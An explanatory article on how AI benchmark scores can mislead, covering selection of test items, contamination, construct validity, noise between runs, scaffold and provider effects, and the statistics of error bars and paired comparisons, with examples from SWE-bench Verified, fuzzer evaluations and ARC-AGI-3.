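# Validity of AI capability and safety benchmarks: choice of test items, overfitting and statistical reporting

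## What a benchmark score estimates and how it can be wrong

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to measure how capable or safe a system is and to compare systems. The practice dates from the late 1980s. After funding years of AI research that fell far short of its promises, the US defence research agency DARPA began to set research groups the same concrete problem and score their programs on data the groups had not seen, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), expect benchmarks to be central when regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

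Suppose a system scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task comes from a problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The change is then run against tests that the system cannot see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already passed and are run again to check that the change broke nothing else. The change counts as a solution only if all the tests pass.

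A score of 70% therefore means that the system's changes passed the tests for 350 of the 500 problems in one run. The projects fixed these problems long ago, so most readers use the score to draw conclusions about other tasks. A company wants to know how the system will do on its own code, and a safety team wants to know how much programming the system could do without help.

### Items, runs and setups

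An item is one question, task, scenario or program used to test a system. A run is one complete attempt at an item or a whole benchmark; many papers call it a trial. A ranking lists several systems in order of score.

The setup is everything around the tested system that can change its score: the prompt, the settings, the tools, the time limit, the provider that serves the model, and the judge that marks the answers. It also includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and calls it repeatedly so that it can act as an agent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI documents its own tests, shows how many details a setup involves. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 items because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, where a model could look up the human fix. It also caps how much text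 a model may read and write. When it upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits together in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

Changing the scaffold, the software that runs a model on a task, can shift its score by far more than the gap between competing models. OpenAI cites GPT-4 results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its setup together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

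### From these items to a wider class of tasks

Even with the setup fixed, "70%" can refer to three quantities: the share of items solved in one run, the average the system would reach on the same 500 items over endless runs, or its average on all tasks of the kind those items represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute, calls the second "benchmark accuracy" and the third "generalized accuracy". When two models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy, it can still be unclear which has the higher generalized accuracy, because another selection of items might have favoured the other model.

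To say anything about the wider class, an analyst needs an assumption about how the items came into the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the step from a benchmark to new items of the same kind:

- the items are independent of the model, so that, for instance, nobody trained the model on them;
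- the items are independent draws from a single distribution;
- there are enough of them.

Weaker versions can suffice, but they may require more data or support a narrower conclusion.

Benchmark makers rarely choose items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling, sometimes mixed with other methods, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore does not predict how it handles large numbers.

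SWE-bench Verified was also heavily selected. Three annotators, all software developers, checked each of 1,699 randomly chosen items from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. It then included as many of the remaining long tasks as it could and filled the other places at random. The annotators estimated that only 45 of the final 500 items would take an experienced developer more than an hour, so a system could fail all 45 and still score 91%. A 70% score is therefore mostly evidence of how well a system makes short, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects.

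A claim about "software engineering" needs more support than a claim about similar test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two further steps. The first is extrapolating to other benchmarks, which requires that results hold up under other data and other scoring rules. The second is extending the claim to the task as people ordinarily understand it, which requires that the items cover the essential parts of the task and that the scoring rule rewards doing it well. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program has to name what a photograph shows. Absolute scores on ImageNet carried over poorly to related sets of images, but the order of the models stayed largely intact, so they accept ImageNet as evidence about rankings and advise caution about error rates. This result comes from one field, so it doesn't show that rankings of language models are equally stable.

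Some researchers think that benchmark scores cannot support the broadest claims about a model's ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that a benchmark of general ability does not exist, because every dataset is designed, subjective and limited. The objection is weaker for a narrow claim, such as one about short Python repairs, because an evaluator can write down and check what the claim covers.

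### Random and systematic error

Random error arises because a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next, and because a different sample of 500 items might have included a few more that the model can solve. This error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and it shrinks as more data are collected.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. For a score of 70% on 500 independently drawn items, it is about 2 percentage points. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the estimate, and the 95% interval for this score runs from roughly 66% to 74%. If many evaluators repeated the test with fresh items and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

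Systematic error shifts a score in the same direction every time, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. Suppose a system solves 73% of tasks of a certain kind, but faulty tests reject its correct answer on 3 tasks in every 100, so its expected score is 70%. If it scores 70% on 500 items, the 95% confidence interval is 66% to 74%, which contains the true 73%. With the same score on 50,000 items from the same source, the interval narrows to between 69.6% and 70.4% and no longer contains the true value.

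SWE-bench Verified scores have systematic errors in both directions, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 items that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. A competent solution may well count as a failure on these items, which number about 82 and make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Contamination, the presence of items or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some items. The two errors do not reliably cancel, since each model has seen different material in training, and error bars on the published scores would not have revealed either one. OpenAI has stopped reporting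 scores on the benchmark.

Unrepresentative items are a third source of systematic error, and the size of the error depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, which distorts conclusions about a programmer's working week but not about short repairs.

### Reliability and construct validity

Educational testers have long distinguished between a test's reliability and its construct validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, from Smarter Balanced, an organisation that produces school tests in the United States, says that students of the same ability should get the same result whichever items they receive. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property the test is supposed to measure.

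An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An evaluator wants to rank five systems by their skill in arithmetic, and writes the sums as long stories in French. The evaluator then repeats the test with new stories, and finally gives the systems the sums alone.

| System | French stories, first set | French stories, second set | Rank on both sets | Rank on bare sums | Rank difference | Squared |
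|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 81% | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 74% | 75% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 66% | 65% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 58% | 59% | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 41% | 40% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Rank agreement describes how similarly two tests order the same systems. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient, written ρ. For n systems without ties, with d as the difference between a system's two ranks,

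ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. Between the two sets of French stories, every rank difference is zero, so ρ is 1. Between the stories and the bare sums, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 0.1. The French test ranks the systems the same way both times, but that ranking is almost unrelated to how well they do arithmetic. It most likely reflects how well each system reads French.

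With so few systems, the coefficient moves in large jumps. If two neighbours in a ranking of five swap places, ρ falls from 1 to 0.9, whereas the same swap among twenty systems lowers ρ by less than 0.002. High values also arise easily by chance. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and 5 of those rankings have a ρ of at least 0.9 with any given ranking.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, report a real case that resembles the French test. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but its ranking agrees more closely with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues say that it may measure reasoning instead, in which case a developer who improved a model's reasoning might report progress on bias. Rank agreement alone doesn't prove that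 BBQ-accuracy measures reasoning, because the other bias benchmarks may have faults of their own or may define bias differently.

### How fuzzers work, and how far they resemble AI models

Software security researchers met many of these problems before language models existed, when they compared fuzzers. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs in another program, the target, by feeding it large numbers of partly random inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The user supplies some seed inputs, which for an image converter could be a few ordinary image files or just an empty file. The fuzzer picks one, mutates it, for instance by flipping some of its bits, and runs the target on the result. If the target crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that a programmer can reproduce the fault. Many fuzzers, including the widely used AFL,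 also record which parts of the target's code each input runs, and add inputs that reach new code to the pool for further mutation. The fuzzer repeats this process until it reaches a goal or runs out of time.

Evaluators can score a fuzzer by code coverage (how much of the target's code its inputs reach), by crashes, or by the number of separate bugs it finds. Crashes are easy to count but misleading, because a single bug can crash a program on thousands of different inputs. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had classed as distinct to 9 fixes in the target's code. The number of separate bugs is closest to what users want from a fuzzer. Coverage is a proxy for that number, but Klees and colleagues warn that the two may be only weakly related, so using coverage as a score raises a question of construct validity.

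Comparing two fuzzers has much the same structure as comparing two AI models, and the outcome readers remember is a ranking. The target programs are the items (fuzzing papers call the set a suite and each program in it a benchmark), while the seeds and the time limit belong to the setup. Chance affects every run, so a fair comparison needs repeated runs. *Magma* (2020), which presents a fuzzing benchmark with known bugs, also stresses this. The items are few, with a median of seven real-world programs in the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues examined.

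The resemblance is limited because a fuzzer such as AFL follows rules that its programmers wrote and has no training data that could contain the target's bugs. Fuzzing therefore has no counterpart to the contamination found in SWE-bench Verified, and it is poor evidence on memorisation by models. It is still useful evidence on overfitting by people, because a fuzzer's designers can adjust its rules until it does well on familiar targets.

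The data also differ in form, since an AI benchmark often yields hundreds of passes and failures while a fuzzing experiment yields bug counts from a handful of programs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), which draws on some 733,000 processor-hours of experiments, notes that the number of bugs found is normally in single digits. One extra bug can change a fuzzer's rank, so shifts in fuzzer rankings can't be used to estimate how much a ranking based on 500 items would shift.

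Fuzzing researchers also measure something easier to verify, because a programmer can confirm a bug by fixing it and checking that the crash disappears. No such check exists for reasoning or harmlessness. Some benchmark papers don't define what they measure, and Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions in the rest to be contested.

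## Variation between runs and between test setups

Running the same model twice on the same benchmark will usually give two different scores, because language models choose their words partly at random. The choice of test items adds a separate random error. Evaluators need to know how large each error is, because more runs reduce only the error from the model's random word choices.

### Variation between items and between runs

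Variance measures how widely values spread: it is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose an evaluator picks an item at random, runs the model on it once, and gives 1 mark for a solution and 0 for a failure. If p is the model's chance of solving a particular item, the law of total variance splits the variance of the mark into two parts:

variance of the mark = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p) across items.

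The variance of p, the model's probability of solving an item, is large when some items are much harder for the model than others. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the score across repeated answers to one item. It is zero for an item the model always solves or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time.

In a hypothetical example, a model always solves 40% of items, solves another 40% half the time, and never solves the other 20%. Its average score is 60%. The variance between runs is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the variance between items is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.14. With N items and K runs, the variance of the score is 0.14/N + 0.10/(N × K), and the standard error is its square root.

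| Items | Runs | Answers to pay for | Part from items | Part from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.00001 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0001 | 1.5 points |

Averaging ten runs reduces the error in the score a little, and ninety more runs reduce it hardly any further, because the choice of items alone causes an error of 3.7 points. A score based on 1,000 answers is far more precise when each answer is to a different item than when the answers come from repeated runs on fewer items.

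This assumes that the evaluator wants to know about the wider class of items. If only these 100 items matter, variation between items no longer adds to the standard error, and averaging ten runs instead of one cuts it from 3.2 points to 1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where a candidate only has to know those questions.

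### Comparing two models on the same items

The balance between item variation and run variation changes when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose a second model matches the first except that it solves the middle group of items in 60% of attempts instead of 50%, which brings its average to 64%. If the evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item (a paired comparison), most of the variation between items cancels out, because the same items are easy or hard for both models. The item part of the variance falls from 0.14 to 0.0024, while the run part rises to 0.196 because each model adds its own randomness. With 100 items and one run per model, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per model, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

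Wang measured how far real models behave like this. He calls the variation between repeated answers "prediction noise", the variation from the choice of items "data noise", and the two together "total noise". In his "all-pairs paired method", he uses item-by-item results from many models to calculate the variance of the difference between every pair of models. Where there are several answers per item, he splits that variance into prediction noise and data noise. He applied the method to millions of answers on many benchmarks.

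Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. It was about twice as large on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. It was about six times as large when Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same version of a model. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 12 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Pairing the scores reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

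Total noise turned out to be predictable. With one answer per item, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is now the average score and N is the number of items. For two models scoring near 70% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

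Wang suggests that models agree so closely about which items are hard because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. The balance between the two kinds of noise also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All the benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, so the finding may not hold for graded essays or ratings of harmfulness.

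An analyst who estimates data noise from averages over a few runs has to subtract the prediction noise that remains in those averages. With five answers per item on MATH500, leaving out this correction produced an error of about 70% in the estimate.

### Repeated runs of agents

Agents work through an item in many steps, so a small early difference can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after it could therefore see a 3-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

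Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate variation between runs. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so identical runs should in theory give identical answers. But rounding in the calculations depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. This can change which token the model picks, and that token influences all later ones. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the item.

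The standard deviation, a measure of how far single runs typically fall from their average, was 1.5 points in the median combination. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to the 500 items in the benchmark, since repeated runs give no information about how much the score depends on the choice of items. The formula above can be used to estimate that additional uncertainty roughly. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which accounts for about half of the total variance. As an estimate of the model's score on similar items, a single run has a standard error of about 2.1 points when both sources of variation are included. Averaging over any number of runs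 would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of items.

An average also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of the items at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The higher figure is more relevant to users who can check every answer and try again, and the lower one to users who have to rely on each answer.

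Other measurements from 2026 also showed large differences between identical runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0, as did 12.7% of 820 tasks with another model. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result. Half the share of changed tasks therefore estimates the average run-to-run variance per task. For the 980 tasks this is about 0.06, so run-to-run variation would give the pass rate a standard error of only 0.8 points if the tasks varied independently. They may not have, since the pass rate in one project dropped from 30% to 0%.

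A benchmark's total score can stay stable between runs while many individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one setup five times, and the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, although 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), the main grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the grades do not show which model is better. *EvoWeb* also notes that three runs give only a coarse estimate of the variation and that its figures exclude variation from the choice of the 32 applications.

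### AFL against AFLFast

In 2018, Klees and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind on fuzzers, comparing AFL with AFLFast, a newer fuzzer built on AFL's code. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times in every setup, for 24 hours per run, and counted the crashing inputs that AFL classes as distinct. Three of the five targets, nm, objdump and cxxfilt, come from binutils, a collection of programming tools. The other two, FFmpeg and gif2png, process video and images.

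Over 30 runs on nm, with an empty file as the starting input, the median number of crashes found was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. But one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashes and one run of AFLFast found about 800, so anyone who saw only those two runs would have preferred AFL. On FFmpeg, the medians were almost equal, but the best AFL run found 550 crashes and the worst AFLFast run found 150.

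The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours. The last column shows the result of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to find more crashes than the other's. The valid file was a small, well-formed input that the researchers made for each program.

| Target | Starting input | AFL | AFLFast | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | empty file | 448 | 1,239 | yes |
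| nm | valid file | 23 | 24 | no |
| objdump | empty file | 6.5 | 29 | yes |
| objdump | valid file | 5 | 6 | yes |
| cxxfilt | empty file | 540.5 | 1,400 | yes |
| cxxfilt | valid file | 572.5 | 1,364 | yes |
| FFmpeg | empty file | 382.5 | 369.5 | no |
| FFmpeg | valid file | 102 | 129 | yes |
| gif2png | empty file | 39 | 51 | no |

When fuzzing started from an empty file, AFLFast was clearly ahead on all three binutils programs, but there was no significant difference on either image program. A researcher who tested only binutils would have reported a general improvement. The starting input mattered as much as the target. Starting from a valid file removed AFLFast's lead on nm and gave it a modest lead on FFmpeg. The effect was even stronger for a third fuzzer, AFL with coverage tracking switched off. On FFmpeg, it found no crashes from the empty file and about 5,000 from the valid one,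 which moved it from last place to first.

The time limit could reverse which fuzzer performed better. On nm with three sample files as starting inputs, no AFL run had found a crash after 6 hours, while the median AFLFast run had found 4. After 24 hours, the medians were 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast. Both differences were statistically significant, so an evaluator who stopped at 6 hours would have had strong support for the opposite ranking.

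Crash counts probably exaggerate these effects, because a single bug can produce thousands of crashes. On cxxfilt, AFLFast's lead in crashes was highly significant (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but its lead in separate bugs just missed significance (p = 0.066). Klees and colleagues accept that starting inputs and time limits might matter less if they had counted bugs throughout. Crash counts also have no upper limit, whereas AI scores are limited to between 0% and 100%, so the size of these swings doesn't carry over to AI benchmarks. The same kind of error can still arise there, however. In the fuzzing tests, 30 careful runs settled which fuzzer was better in one setup but gave no indication that another setup would change the answer.

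### Scaffolds, providers and default settings

AI evaluators make many such choices, often by accepting their software's default settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter article that gives its authors' own views, examines GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions. Four widely used programs for running it give the model different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and scores varied just as much when nothing in the setup changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether changing the prompt or temperature shifts scores by a few points.

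Scaffolds have a clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Each scaffold has its own tools, prompts and temperature.

Evaluators of open models also have to choose a provider, because many companies offer the same model over the internet. Epoch AI sent GPQA Diamond questions to several open models through different providers, averaged four runs each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Many of the differences came from technical faults. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI marked failed requests as wrong in this experiment, although it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. One provider failed to pass on the setting for how long a model should reason, so all three levels gave the same performance.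 Providers had more trouble with a newly released model than with established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a launch.

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games that a system must work out without instructions. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness (its term for a scaffold), only the notes that a model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so only scores in the same row of this table can be compared fairly.

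| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected both Astra's scores and how much they varied with reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, while in the other they stayed within about 3 points. Whether extra reasoning appears to help Astra therefore depends on the harness used.

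OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

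ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither gives the one correct score, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

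Comparisons over time have the same weakness when a developer changes its setup between releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 4 on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning off. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, and later returned to 5 runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used a subset of 477 items. Part of the apparent progress from one model to the next may therefore come from changes in the setup.

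### Why more runs do not remove a setup effect

A fixed setup shifts every run in the same way, so the shift remains in the average however many runs an evaluator adds. To include it in the earlier example, suppose that moving between reasonable setups changes the model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, a variance of 0.0009. If the evaluator uses S setups and spreads R runs per item evenly over them, the variance of the score is roughly

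0.0009/S + 0.14/N + 0.10/(N × R).

With 1,000 items and ten runs in one setup, the standard error is 3.2 points. An interval calculated from those runs would use a standard error of only 1.2 points, because runs in one setup don't show how scores vary between setups. With a single setup, the true standard error would be at least 3 points even with unlimited items and runs. Doing one run in each of ten setups produces the same number of answers and reduces the standard error to 1.5 points.

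*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much different sources contribute to the variance of scores in real evaluations. The method comes from psychological testing, where researchers use it to decide how many human raters, items and occasions to include in a study. In one case, three language models judged whether responses were safe on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. Prompt wording and temperature on their own made almost no difference. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another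 5%.

Three judges and 36 prompts are a small sample for estimating general percentages, and judges who agreed could still be wrong. Messing also treats the judges as a sample from a wider group, so his intervals are too wide for someone interested only in those three. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded his salary for the work.

The results were quite different for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key rather than a judge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter and so left many responses cut off. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of prompt wording to 70%. The size of a setup effect therefore depends heavily on which setups an evaluator accepts as fair versions of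 the same test.

More data can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing had model judges compare pairs of chatbot answers and calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

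The same problem affects Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The leaderboard for version 2.1 requires at least five public runs per task (*DeltaSelect*, 2026), which reduces only the variation between runs. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds on version 2.0. The published intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When he also accounted for the choice of tasks and for how each model's score changed with the scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

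Evaluators can check whether a ranking depends on the setup by running every model in every setup. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues allows this check. In a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the items and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview was trained, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so chance explains very little of the change in the gap between the models. Someone choosing between them therefore needs results from a scaffold like the one they plan to use.

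## Computing error bars and comparing two systems

Once an evaluator has fixed the setup, they can use a few standard formulas to compute a confidence interval from the item-by-item results. In 2024, Miller gave the first full account of many of these formulas for language models, drawing on the statistics of experiments in other sciences. Suppose System A solves 350 of 500 items (70%) and System B solves 365 (73%), with one run each. A reader wants to know whether B would also do better on other items of the same kind.

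### The standard error of one score

If sᵢ is the mark on item i, s̄ the average mark and n the number of items, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

When every mark is 0 or 1, the standard error is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). This is 2.05 percentage points for System A (√(0.70 × 0.30/500)) and 1.99 points for System B. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 66.0% to 74.0% for A and from 69.1% to 76.9% for B. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. That distribution applies here because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed even if the values themselves are not.

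Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the formula for marks of 0 and 1 even on benchmarks with partial credit, where, as Miller notes, it tends to make intervals too wide. A more serious mistake is to run 500 items ten times and treat the results as 5,000 independent answers. For a 70% score, this gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, but the correct figure is 2.05 if the system solves the same items every time. The evaluator should average the ten marks for each item, then compute the standard error from the 500 averages.

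### Comparing two systems on the same items

If A and B had worked on separate sets of items, their errors would be independent and the variances would add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.05² + 1.99²) = 2.85 points.

The interval for B's lead would then be 3 ± 5.6 points, or −2.6 to 8.6. It includes zero, so A could still be the better system.

In fact both systems worked on the same 500 items, and the item-by-item results contain more information than the two totals. Suppose they look like this:

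| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 335 | 15 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 |

A paired comparison subtracts A's mark from B's on each item. The difference is +1 on 30 items, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 455, so the mean difference is 0.03, or 3 points. The variance of the differences is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.0891/500), or 1.33 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the systems were equally good, is about 0.025. Without pairing, it would be 0.29.

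An evaluator who has only the two standard errors can get the same result from the correlation r between the systems' marks:

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B).

Here r is 0.78. Miller therefore recommends that developers publish the correlation, the difference and its standard error along with the scores.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the systems disagree. If B alone had solved 60 items and A alone 45, the scores would still be 73% and 70%, but the standard error would be 2.04 points and the interval would run from −1.0 to 7.0. This case is closer to what happens with real models, since Wang's rule of thumb implies about 100 disagreements between two models at this level. Readers can't tell which case applies from two published totals.

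Checking whether the error bars of two scores overlap, as readers without item-level results often do, is too strict a test of whether the systems differ. The intervals for A and B overlap by almost 5 points, yet the paired comparison with 45 disagreements gives fairly good evidence that B is better.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each item as an independent draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one text or one question in several languages. A system that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one text give less information than ten unrelated ones.

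Clustered standard errors take this into account. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the root and divides by the number of items:

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (s − s̄))²).

If related items tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. If all items in a group always have the same result, the group counts as one observation. For a paired comparison, the analyst replaces the scores in the formula with the differences between the two systems' scores.

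Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, where 250 school mathematics problems each appear in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which averages about three questions per text, it rose by only 10%.

An evaluator planning a test can use a shortcut called the design effect. If each group has m items and items in the same group have a correlation of ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 500 items came from 50 sources, ten from each, and B's advantage over A had a within-source correlation of only 0.05. The variance would grow by a factor of 1.45, and the paired interval would widen to run from −0.2 to 6.2 points, so B's advantage would no longer be significant.

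*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how error bars are affected when several problems come from the same template. It used real results on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from templates. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, a small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score in 99% of samples with 100 templates but only 51% of samples with ten.

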